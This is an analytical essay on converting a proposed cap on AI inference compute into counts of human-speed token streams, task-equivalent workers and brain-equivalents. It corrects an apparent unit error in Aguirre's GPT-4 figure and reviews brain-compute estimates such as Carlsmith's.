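A human speed can be stated per second or per working day, and mixing the two changes the number of workers by a factor of three, because people work about eight hours a day but a stream can run for 24. At 8.4 tokens per second, a stream that never stops produces about 730,000 tokens a day, about what three people produce in a working day at Epoch AI's rate.

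Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-5 in autumn 2025 is 19 trillion tokens a day. Divided by 240,000 tokens per person, that gives about 80 million workers. Divided by the number of seconds in a day and then by 8.4, it gives about 26 million streams running at any one moment. Both are correct, because each stream covers three eight-hour shifts. (Epoch AI itself warns against taking the 80 million at face value, since a model's token may not be worth as much as a person's.)

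A cap in FLOP/s limits how much can run at one moment, so it directly determines the number of streams. An estimator who wants to count people working eight-hour days instead should multiply that number by three and state the adjustment.

### The unit error in Aguirre's figure

Aguirre explains his range of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s in a footnote. He multiplies 560 teraFLOP per token, a figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, by 7 tokens per second. The product is 3.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which he gives as about 3 × 10^15. He repeats the calculation in Keep the Future Human.

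The 560 figure dates to July 2023, when Patel and Wong published their report on GPT-4's design for SemiAnalysis subscribers. A list of the details appeared on Twitter the next day, and Thompson (2023) kept a copy on his web page about the model. The list gives about 280 billion parameters and "~560 TFLOPs" per token. At 2 FLOP per parameter, 280 billion parameters need 560 billion FLOP, so the leaked figure is a thousand times too high.

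Other numbers in the leaked text confirm the mistake. The text gives about 3,700 teraFLOP per token for a dense model with all 1.8 trillion of GPT-4's parameters active, but the 2-FLOP rule gives 3.6 teraFLOP. The writer evidently applied the rule correctly in both places but used the wrong unit.

The training figures lead to the same conclusion. According to Thompson's copy, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens with 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, or 1.65 trillion FLOP per token. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. Running GPT-4 should therefore take about 550 billion FLOP per token, which is close to the corrected figure. If each token took 560 teraFLOP to generate, training would have taken about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. That is more than 20 times Aguirre's own training cap, and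 he cites an estimate of only 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4's training.

OpenAI's prices also rule out the higher figure. The leaked text describes OpenAI running GPT-4 on clusters of 128 A100s, the Nvidia chips that preceded the H100, each with a peak of about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 560 teraFLOP per token, a cluster running at peak would produce only 69 tokens per second across all users. At the leaked text's price of $1 per chip-hour, the hardware alone would cost about $0.52 per 1,000 tokens. Patel and Wong report that OpenAI was selling 1,000 tokens for $0.06.

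With the right unit, the calculation is:

560 billion FLOP per token × 7 tokens per second = 3.9 × 10^12 FLOP/s

OpenAI has never confirmed the 280 billion active parameters, but the leaked figures are inconsistent whatever GPT-4's real size, so the correction doesn't depend on that number. The result is also consistent with Epoch AI's range for the newer GPT-5 of 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives 0.7 to 4.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s at the same speed.

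A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s of delivered compute would therefore allow about 25 million streams of GPT-4 with short contexts. Aguirre's range gives 10,000 to 100,000 streams. He notes that the range also matches rough estimates of the human brain's computing capacity, which may have made it look better supported than it was.

### Aguirre's estimates from hardware

Aguirre gives two other reasons for his figure, and neither depends on the unit error. In the 2023 essay he says GPT-4 needs about 128 A100s to run fast enough. Together these have a peak of 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, four times the top of his range, but a cluster serves many users at once.

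The leaked text has enough detail to estimate how many human-speed streams the cluster can run. It puts the cost of running GPT-4 on this cluster at "$0.0049 cents" per 1,000 tokens. This must mean $0.0049, because at $0.000049 the cluster would have to produce ten times as many tokens as its peak FLOP/s allows. At $128 an hour, the cluster produces about 7,250 tokens per second, enough for roughly 1,000 people at 7 tokens per second each. Each stream's share of the hardware is 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s at peak, a thousandth of what Aguirre's reading implies.

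*Keep the Future Human* cites an Nvidia brochure for its figure of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s for Llama 3.1 405B. At 810 billion FLOP per token and 7 tokens per second, Llama needs 5.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about a fiftieth of that. Low utilisation explains part of the gap. Erdil's model of inference for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s has 18% utilisation, which raises the peak compute per stream to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

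The remaining factor of ten could come from the speed of each stream. Erdil's typical setup has eight H100s serving 58 users. Dividing the chips' peak 8-bit speed by 58 gives 2.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s per user, very close to the brochure's figure. But each user receives 61 tokens per second, nearly nine times Aguirre's human speed. If Nvidia calculated its figure in a similar way, the figure is a reasonable estimate of the hardware used to serve one customer, but much too high for one human-speed stream.

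| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s per stream | Streams at 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, a whole cluster of 128 A100s for one stream | 4 × 10^16 | 2,600 |
| Aguirre's range | 10^15 to 10^16 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia brochure | 3 × 10^14 | 330,000 |
| GPT-4, peak compute, cluster shared by about 1,000 users | 3.7 × 10^13 | 2.7 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B, delivered compute | 5.7 × 10^12 | 18 million |
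| GPT-4, delivered compute | 3.9 × 10^12 | 25 million |

### What a hardware figure can still measure

Dividing a cap by the hardware for a whole cluster gives the wrong number of streams, but the cluster's size does show roughly how much hardware an operator needs to run a large model at a useful speed at all. GPT-4's chips have to hold all 1.8 trillion parameters in memory, so an operator needs much of the same equipment to serve one user as to serve a thousand.

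The hardware also limits the speed of a single stream. The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* puts the limit at about 50 tokens per second for one model. On a newer server with eight B200s, NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta's Llama 4 Maverick* reports more than 1,000 tokens per second for one user of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. The server's peak of about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 16 bits is close to the top of Aguirre's range, but that one stream runs about 120 times as fast as a person thinks, by Epoch AI's figure. 10^16 FLOP/s is therefore a reasonable estimate of the hardware for one very fast thinker.

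If the cap applies to peak compute, the calculation should also account for hardware. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index (November 2026) is a better way to compare hardware here than peak FLOP/s because it includes memory and communication between chips.

Long prompts bring the peak compute per stream closest to Aguirre's range. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 running Kimi K2.6 produces about 150 tokens per second when each prompt has 128,000 tokens. That is enough for 18 streams at 8.4 tokens per second, and each stream's share of the chip is 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. GPT-4 has nearly nine times as many active parameters as Kimi K2.6. If the hardware per stream rose in proportion, a model of GPT-4's size would need about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s per stream, just inside the bottom of the range. This figure is probably too high for agents that reuse most of their context.

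## Counting the tokens that a piece of work takes

A model that writes as fast as a person thinks can still be slower or faster than that person at a job, because it may need more or fewer tokens to finish. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would take. By contrast, OpenAI's o3 used tens of millions of tokens on each of a set of puzzles that people solve in under two minutes. An estimate of AI labour therefore needs a second unit besides the human-speed stream. This unit, the task-equivalent worker, is enough AI output per working day to match what one person finishes in that time, on tasks the AI can do.

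For software and office work, models have recently needed roughly 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work, not counting text reread from a cache. That is 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person thinking in words uses in an hour.

### Dividing tokens by human hours

The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose tasks that the model can do and that skilled people have done against the clock.
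2. Count the tokens the model uses when it succeeds.
3. Divide the tokens by the human hours.

Epoch AI counted the tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks from METR, a research organisation that times people and AI models on the same work. On a task that takes a person an hour, such as debugging a program, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens, or 28 to 280 for each second of human work. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, compared with 240,000 when the count is based on thinking speed. Epoch AI was unsure which basis was better, so it combined them to reach its published estimate of 7 million workers for OpenAI.

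The method works better for averages than for single tasks. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. Experts had already estimated how long a professional developer would need for each problem. Problems that take people longer used more tokens on average, but the correlation was modest (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Even on the same problem, a model's longest run typically used about twice as many tokens as its shortest.

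Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same task. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the models ranked much the same on problems they all solved. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* describes Mythos, an Anthropic model that costs five times as much per token as the company's Opus but solves the same problem with fewer tokens. An estimate that combines GPT-5's tokens per task with Kimi's low compute per token will overstate the number of workers, because no existing model has both.

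The same text can take a different number of tokens in different versions of a model. Anthropic's guide for customers moving from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 warns that a text may take up to 1.35 times as many tokens in the newer version, according to The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6*. Tokens per task and FLOP per token should therefore come from the same model version.

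### New, cached and written tokens

Agents now do most useful AI work. They issue commands, read the results and send nearly the same context back to the model at every step. Bai and colleagues found that agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens on a software problem as a model uses in a chat about code, mainly because of this repeated input.

A token count for an agent means little until the estimator divides it into three kinds:

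- New input is text that the model processes for the first time, such as a file it has just opened.
- Cached input is earlier text whose processed form the server has kept.
- Output is what the model writes, including its reasoning.

Under the 2-FLOP rule, a new input token takes as much arithmetic as an output token. A cached token doesn't go through the model's weights again, but each new token must still be compared with it. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which reports the tokens used by agents that design statistical models, therefore lists cached tokens separately and warns against treating their compute as comparable to that of other tokens.

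When Bai and colleagues ran their experiments, OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, $1.25 for new input and $0.125 for cached input. Output cost eight times as much as new input largely because the hardware has to wait for memory when generating it. How to count tokens therefore depends on the type of cap. Under a cap on delivered compute, new input and output count equally, and cached input adds only the compute used for attention. Under a cap on peak compute, tokens count according to how long they occupy the hardware, and relative prices are a rough guide to that.

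Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), in *AI Value Capture*, give figures from real use at SemiAnalysis. The firm's staff use about 300 input tokens per output token in the coding agent Claude Code, and over 90% of the input comes from the cache. They put the average price of agent work with Opus 4.7 at $0.99 per million tokens. A cache share of 91% reproduces that price, and a million tokens then divide as follows:

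| Kind of token | Number | Price per million | Share of cost | Share of arithmetic, without attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 907,000 | $0.50 | 46% | 0% |
| New input | 90,000 | $5 | 46% | 96% |
| Output | 3,300 | $25 | 8% | 4% |

Counting all million tokens at the full rate would overstate the arithmetic by a factor of about 11, while counting only the output tokens would understate it by a factor of 28. Attention over long contexts accounts for some of the difference.

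Nishball and colleagues also compared the token cost of several of the firm's jobs with the cost of having people do them. Those examples suggest that eight hours of an analyst's work takes roughly $7 to $30 of tokens, or about 0.9 to 3.8 million tokens per human hour. If the tokens divide as in the table, 80,000 to 350,000 of them are new input or output. Only 3,000 to 13,000 are output, which is fewer than the 30,000 tokens an hour that a person thinks. The firm is enthusiastic about agents and chose which few jobs to publish, and their mix of tokens may differ from that of its coding work.

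In *Compute as People*, Milkweed quotes an older measurement from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. Agents used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens in each eight-hour run. The runs cost about $123 each, against $1,855 for a human expert, and METR noted that better caching could have made them much cheaper. Dividing the token counts by eight gives tokens per hour of running time, which equals tokens per hour of human work only if an agent gets as far in eight hours as a person does.

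| Measurement | Tokens counted | Per human hour | Per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person thinking in words | words, converted | 30,000 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5, METR's software tasks | output, judging by the price Epoch AI applies | 100,000 to 1 million | 28 to 280 |
| RE-Bench agents, per hour of running | output | 62,000 | 17 |
| RE-Bench agents, per hour of running | all | 3.7 million | 1,020 |
| Opus 4.7, office work | output | 3,000 to 13,000 | 0.8 to 3.5 |
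| Opus 4.7, office work | new input and output | 80,000 to 350,000 | 23 to 98 |
| Opus 4.7, office work | all | 0.9 to 3.8 million | 250 to 1,050 |

The rows for GPT-5 and for Opus 4.7's new input and output are the most useful for a cap on delivered compute. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, GPT-5's range comes to between 3 × 10^12 and 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s per worker. At the 12% utilisation that Epoch AI's figures imply for OpenAI, each worker needs 2 × 10^13 to 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s of peak compute.

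Milkweed reached a similar figure from prices. In METR's study, models did about 13 hours of human work for $80, or roughly $6 an hour. That was half of what Amazon charged for an hour on an H100, so he concluded that half an H100 does the work of one person. Half an H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s at 8 bits, near the top of the range for GPT-5. The result depends heavily on the rental price. If an H100 rented for $3 an hour instead of $12, the same $6 would pay for two of them, and the estimate of hardware per worker would be four times as high.

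### The o3 calculation

Aguirre gives a much higher figure for models that reason at length. His example is ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles where the solver must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. He estimates that o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP per puzzle and that competent people take 10 to 100 seconds. Dividing the smallest amount of compute by the longest time gives 10^19 FLOP/s, and dividing the largest by the shortest gives 10^21. His middle figure is 10^20 FLOP/s, the same as his cap, so the cap would allow about one worker of this kind.

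The published token counts suggest that 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP per puzzle is far too high. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two tests of a preview version of o3 on 100 private puzzles. In the larger test, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and scored 87.5%, using 5.7 billion tokens in total, or 57 million per puzzle. A puzzle would take that much compute only if each token took 18 to 180 trillion FLOP, which would mean 9 to 90 trillion active parameters. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 has at most 300 billion.

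OpenAI hasn't published o3's size. If o3 used about as much compute per token as GPT-5, a puzzle took between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^19 FLOP, and a cap on delivered compute would allow 30 to 1,800 such workers. Aguirre doesn't explain his figure, but it may come from the unit error in his GPT-4 calculation. At 560 teraFLOP per token, 57 million tokens would take 3 × 10^22 FLOP, slightly above his range.

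The number also depends on the score. In the smaller test, o3 scored 75.7% using 335,000 tokens per puzzle across six attempts. The larger test used 170 times as many tokens and scored 12 percentage points higher. At the lower score, the cap would allow 5,000 to 300,000 workers.

None of these workers would solve a single puzzle as quickly as a person. The larger test took 13.8 minutes per puzzle, each attempt ran at about 67 tokens per second, and adding chips would only have allowed more attempts at once. The FLOP/s figures describe hardware that, on average, solves puzzles at the same rate as a person by working on many in parallel.

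### The same scores a year later

By November 2025, eleven months after the o3 test, the same scores cost far less. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 75% for $0.49 per puzzle. ARC Prize now puts the cost of o3's run at that level at $26 per puzzle, about 53 times as much. ARC Prize paid people about $5 per puzzle, about ten times the cost of Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, matched o3's 87.5%. The post gives its cost as "presumably" $44 per puzzle, about a hundredth of the $4,560 for o3.

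Prices are only a rough guide to compute. The forum post gives o3's cost at the 75% level as $200, but ARC Prize now lists the same run at $26. OpenAI never released that version of o3, so ARC Prize uses the prices of other OpenAI models, and it switched to a cheaper model's prices in December 2025. The fall in price from o3 to Gemini also reflects cheaper hardware and different profit margins. The last two rows of this table still assume that compute fell in proportion to price.

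| Case | Score | FLOP/s per worker | Workers under a cap of 10^20 delivered FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, Aguirre's estimate | 87.5% | 10^19 to 10^21 | 0.1 to 10 |
| o3, from token counts | 87.5% | 6 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^18 | 30 to 1,800 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, from price | 87.5% | 6 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^16 | 3,000 to 180,000 |
| o3, from token counts | 75.7% | 3 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^16 | 5,000 to 300,000 |
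| Gemini 3 Pro, from price | 75% | 6 × 10^12 to 4 × 10^14 | 260,000 to 16 million |

Gemini 3 Pro's range overlaps with GPT-5's on software tasks. Aguirre is right that the first model to reach a new level may need enormous amounts of compute per task. But on ARC-AGI, most of the excess disappeared within a year, so a worker count based on a record-setting run goes out of date quickly. ARC-AGI may exaggerate how fast costs fall in general, since developers can train on its public puzzles, as OpenAI did with o3.

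### Failed runs

A count based on successful runs leaves out the tokens spent on failures. If failed runs use as many tokens as successful ones, multiplying the number of workers by the success rate corrects for this, because the average number of attempts per success is one divided by the success rate. At 80% success, an estimate of 100,000 workers falls to 80,000.

Failed runs are usually longer, though. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares coding agents on bugs that need changes in several places. Codex, OpenAI's agent, used 32.5% more input tokens and 156% more output tokens when it failed than when it succeeded. For Google's Gemini CLI, the increases were 440% and 233%. Part of the difference arises because agents fail more often on hard bugs, which take more tokens anyway. Bai and colleagues also found that agents in expensive runs kept reopening and re-editing the same files. A fuller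 formula allows for the extra length, where p is the success rate:

tokens per finished task = tokens per success + tokens per failure × (1 − p) ÷ p

With Codex's output tokens and a 50% success rate, a finished task takes 3.6 times as many tokens as a successful run, compared with 2 times under the simple rule. At an 80% success rate, it takes 1.6 times as many, compared with 1.25 under the simple rule.

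Both versions assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) points out that a model which misreads a task tends to misread it again, so the real number of attempts is higher. The results from Bai and colleagues show how strongly failures cluster. All eight models solved 230 of the 500 problems, and all eight failed on 100. If the models' successes were independent, each model would need a 91% success rate for all eight to solve that many, and at that rate all eight would fail on practically none.

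It is therefore better to separate the tasks a model can't do from those it sometimes gets wrong. Retries won't help with the first group, so those tasks don't belong in a count of task-equivalent workers. The formula should use the success rate on the remaining tasks. Any tokens the model uses on impossible tasks before someone stops it add to the total.

### Checking

A person or a model has to check the work for failures. If another copy of the model does this, the tokens it uses count as part of the job. Aguirre describes a system in which one copy proposes several solutions to a maths problem, a second checks each of them and a third writes up the result. A checker that uses half as many tokens as the original work raises the tokens per human hour by half and cuts the number of workers by a third.

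Human checking reduces the labour that AI workers save and may limit how many a company can use, though it doesn't change how many the hardware can run. If a reviewer needs six minutes to check each hour's worth of AI work, ten AI workers keep one person busy, for a net gain of nine workers. A company with 5,000 reviewers could then use 50,000 AI workers, even if its chips could run more. If review takes 30 minutes, the same staff can supervise only 10,000, and checking uses up half the labour saved.

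Review times vary too much between tasks to use a standard allowance. An automatic test can check a software fix in seconds, while checking a legal argument may take an expert nearly as long as writing it. Human work also needs checking, so an estimator should subtract only the extra review that AI work requires.

### Working hours

A machine can work all 168 hours of the week and a full-time employee works about 40, so hardware that matches one person's pace around the clock does the work of 4.2 employees. This includes the factor of three for eight-hour days, which applies to human-speed streams, and a factor of 1.4 for weekends.

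It is easy to apply this correction twice. Epoch AI's worker count already includes the factor of three, so only the factor of 1.4 for weekends could still be applied. A calculation that divides a cap in FLOP/s by FLOP/s per worker needs the full 4.2. The correction also assumes enough work to keep the machines busy at night, which is more likely for a research project than for a service that answers customers during the day.

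These corrections partly cancel out. For example, 300,000 tokens per human hour is 83 tokens per second. An 80% success rate raises that to 104, assuming failed runs are no longer than successful ones. Six minutes of human review per hour raises it to 116 for each net hour of labour saved. Dividing by 4.2, because the AI runs continuously, gives 28 tokens per second for each full-time employee. This is about a third of the starting figure and a little over three times the speed of human thought.

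### Jobs that AI can only partly do

One objection to calling this output a number of "workers" is that no current model can do a whole job. A software engineer also talks to customers, trains colleagues and decides what is worth building, and a million task-equivalent workers can't replace a million engineers if models can't do those parts of the job.

Epoch AI accepts the point but says its count applies only to tasks AI can do. It says OpenAI could not take over the jobs of 7 million people. It expects the count to become more meaningful as models learn to do more tasks, and eventually to be a lower bound on AI's economic effect, because models will also do things that no person can.

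That answers the objection as long as the number is used only for those tasks. The parts of a job that AI can't do limit how much a company gains from the rest. If AI can do 30 hours of a 40-hour job, a person who does only the remaining ten hours can cover four such jobs, with three AI workers doing the other 120 hours. A million AI workers would then need about 333,000 people alongside them, or a million people if AI can do only half the job.

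Tokens per hour are also likely to be higher for tasks that models can't yet do. Milkweed estimates that the chips Nvidia had supplied by the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people, or about 1% of the world's knowledge workers, even if models could do every white-collar task. But his figure of half an H100 per worker comes from tasks that models had already solved. The o3 test suggests that a model that has only just learned a task may need thousands of times more compute, so 8 million was probably too high for work that models couldn't yet do.

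## Using estimates of the brain's computing power

Another way to convert a cap, without counting tokens, is to divide it by the FLOP/s that would match one human brain, which gives a number of brain-equivalents. A common central figure for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, about the peak speed of one H100 at 16 bits. At that figure, a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s allows 100,000 brain-equivalents, though the plausible range is 1,000 to 10 million.

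These figures come from the most thorough review of the subject, Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the review, which he wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He compared estimates based on the brain's signals, its energy use, how fast it moves information, and programs that do the work of one part of it.

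### Counting signals between neurons

The brain has about 10^11 neurons, cells that send electrical pulses called spikes to one another through junctions called synapses. It has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. The most common way to estimate its computing power is to count the spikes that pass through synapses each second and allow some arithmetic for each:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

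Carlsmith gets his low figure of 10^13 FLOP/s by multiplying 10^14 synapses by 0.1 spikes per second and 1 FLOP per spike. For his high figure of 10^17 FLOP/s, he uses 10^15 synapses, 1 spike per second and 100 FLOP per spike.

Older estimates are often higher because they assume that neurons fire more often. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 spikes per second and 5 bits per spike. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as about 10^17 operations per second. Some neurons can fire 100 times a second, but the brain doesn't have the energy for all of them to do so. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. With a rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, Bostrom's calculation gives 2.5 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^15 operations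 per second.

One FLOP per spike is enough if a spike only raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a set amount, because a computer can model that with one addition. The allowance of up to 100 FLOP covers more complicated effects and the synapse changes that let the brain learn. Learning is one of the largest uncertainties. Several simple models of it fit within the allowance, but some of the experts were open to much higher numbers.

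A computer would also have to work out when each neuron fires. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this. For 10^11 neurons, that again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He expects the brain's other signals, such as hormone-like chemicals that spread through the tissue, to add little because most are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes.

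### How much detail to simulate

The count above includes arithmetic for a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not a spike has arrived. With 10^15 synapses, 1,000 updates per synapse per second and one operation per update, this takes 10^18 FLOP/s, ten times the top of the range.

Adding biological detail raises the figure much further. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software. Carlsmith reports their estimates for several levels of detail:

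| What the computer simulates | FLOP/s | Brains at 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 100,000 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 | 100 |
| The chemistry inside cells | 10^25 | 0.00001 |
| Protein complexes | 10^27 | 0.0000001 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | practically none |

In an informal poll at a brain emulation workshop, most attendees expected the necessary level of detail to lie between individual neurons and cell chemistry. If they were right, the cap would allow at most 100 emulated brains.

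However, copying a brain probably takes far more computing than doing its work. For example, multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes a circuit of about 3,000 transistors, so a computer that simulated every transistor would do thousands of operations to reproduce one multiplication. An inference cap limits the work AI can do, and an AI system only has to produce the right output to do that work. The roadmap's higher levels are therefore a poor guide to how many AI workers a cap allows.

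### Scaling up from vision

Another approach is to find a program that does the job of one part of the brain, then scale up its compute to the whole. Moravec (1998), a roboticist, used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each reporting on a small patch of the image. He calculated as follows:

1. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement in one patch.
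2. A million patches, ten times a second, take 10^9 instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it needs about 10^14 instructions per second.

The last step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he had earlier scaled the same retina figure by the number of neurons and got 10^13. Scaling by mass, energy use or number of synapses gives other answers. Carlsmith finds that reasonable scaling factors run from 1,000 to a million, which puts the whole brain between 10^12 and 10^15.

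The retina also does more than Moravec assumed, such as adjusting to changes in brightness and anticipating where a moving object will be. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes that leave the retina, and these networks need about 10^7 to 10^8 FLOP/s per fibre, compared with Moravec's 1,000 instructions per second. Scaling this up in the same way gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. But nobody has shown that the task needs networks that large, so these estimates may be too high.

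Carlsmith tried the same approach with the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An efficient image classifier uses 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. He multiplied this by 100 because people recognise objects more reliably than the classifier. He then assumed that recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, which gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other assumptions gave results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He admits that he largely made up the two adjustments, so the result is at most weak evidence that the synapse-based range isn't far too low.

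### Limits from energy and communication

Physics sets a rough upper limit on the brain's computing power. Under Landauer's principle, a computer at body temperature must release at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat for each bit it erases. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. An ordinary operation on two 8-bit numbers leaves one 8-bit result, so it erases at least 8 bits. An ideal computer running on the same power could therefore do about 10^21 such operations per second. With current circuit designs, which erase about 500 bits per multiplication, the limit would be about 10^19 multiplications per second.

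The ceiling isn't strict, because the brain may not use anything like ordinary arithmetic, and in theory a computer can calculate while erasing almost no bits. But the brain doesn't appear to work near the physical limit. One spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum heat for erasing a bit, so matching the brain is unlikely to take anything close to 10^21 FLOP/s.

Estimates based on communication are lower, though they vary widely. The research group AI Impacts used a benchmark that measures how quickly a supercomputer can follow links through a large network. Treating each spike through a synapse as one link, it estimated that the brain follows 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 links per second. Eight supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link they could follow per second. At the same ratio, the brain would have about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This result isn't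 independent of the synapse count, because both methods start from the same spikes. This one in effect allows over 500 FLOP per spike through a synapse, instead of 1 to 100.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, compared the brain with Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017. He put the traffic between nearby neurons at about 10^11 bytes per second. The V100 moves ten times as much to and from its memory and does 10^14 FLOP/s, which suggests that the brain does no more than 10^14 FLOP/s. Comparing storage instead gives an estimate thousands of times higher. If each synapse stores about one byte, holding as much as one brain would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together would do 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

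### Carlsmith's judgement and other views

Carlsmith gives most weight to the synapse-based range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do any mental task as well as a human brain, given the right software, and he sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. The requirement could plausibly fall between those two figures. If it were 10^21 FLOP/s, the cap would allow only a tenth of a brain.

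He also warns that neuroscientists haven't reached a consensus and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. However, he finds the arguments that his range is too high stronger than the arguments that it is too low. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so a program may not need to model each one. The brain also had to evolve from slow parts that fit inside a skull, a restriction engineers don't have.

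Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, prefers 10^14. One reason for higher estimates is the complicated chemistry inside neurons, which Byrnes argues looks more demanding than it is because nobody knows what most of it does. He compares it to the code of a chess program, which would baffle someone who had never heard of chess, even though a programmer who knows the game could write it in a few days. He thinks the slow chemical processes affect how hard a brain-like AI is to create more than how much compute it needs to run. Nathan Helm-Burger spent several months on the same question, using different sources from Carlsmith's, and arrived at 10^15 or slightly more.

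### Brain-equivalents under the cap

Dividing 10^20 FLOP/s by each estimate gives:

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s per brain | Brain-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Retina, Moravec | 10^14 | 1 million |
| Retina, neural networks | 10^16 to 10^20 | 1 to 10,000 |
| Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | 330 to 10 million |
| Communication, AI Impacts | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 330 to 10,000 |
| Energy ceiling, 8-bit operations | 10^21 | 0.1 |
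| Synapses and spikes | 10^13 to 10^17 | 1,000 to 10 million |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 | 100,000 |

Most of these figures describe an amount of computing that would be enough, which may be well above the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you can study is made of steel. You might work out how many bricks would certainly be enough without knowing whether a better design needed half as many. A count of brain-equivalents is therefore closer to a lower bound than a best estimate. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for one brain, the cap would allow at least 100,000 brain-equivalents with software as good as the brain's, and more with better software.

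As with tokens, the count depends on how the law defines the cap. The estimates assume that memory and communication never slow the arithmetic, so they apply to delivered compute. If the law capped peak compute instead, a utilisation of 5% to 30% would reduce 100,000 brain-equivalents to between 5,000 and 30,000, though nobody knows what utilisation a brain-like system would achieve. Using 8-bit arithmetic would raise the count from 100,000 to 200,000 if the law counted an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one. Eight bits should be precise enough, because measurements suggest that a synapse's strength carries about 5 bits of information and a neuron's voltage 6 or 7.

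Memory could be a tighter limit than arithmetic. At one byte per synapse, storing a brain takes 100 to 1,000 terabytes. The 100,000 H100s that reach the cap at peak have 80 gigabytes each, or 8,000 terabytes together, enough for 8 to 80 different brains. Identical copies could share one set of synapse strengths, just as a language model's users share its weights, and the cap might then allow the full 5,000 to 30,000 copies. But if each copy kept learning from its own work, their synapse strengths would diverge, and the operator would have to store each copy's changes separately. The cap might therefore allow far more copies of one expert than experts with separate experience.

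### Why language models use less

At 7 tokens per second, GPT-4 needs about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly 1/250 of the central brain figure. The cap allows about 25 million such streams but only 100,000 brain-equivalents. Part of the gap comes from size. GPT-4 reportedly has 1.8 trillion parameters, while the brain has at least 50 times as many synapses. (A parameter and a synapse aren't the same thing, but both set how strongly one unit affects another.)

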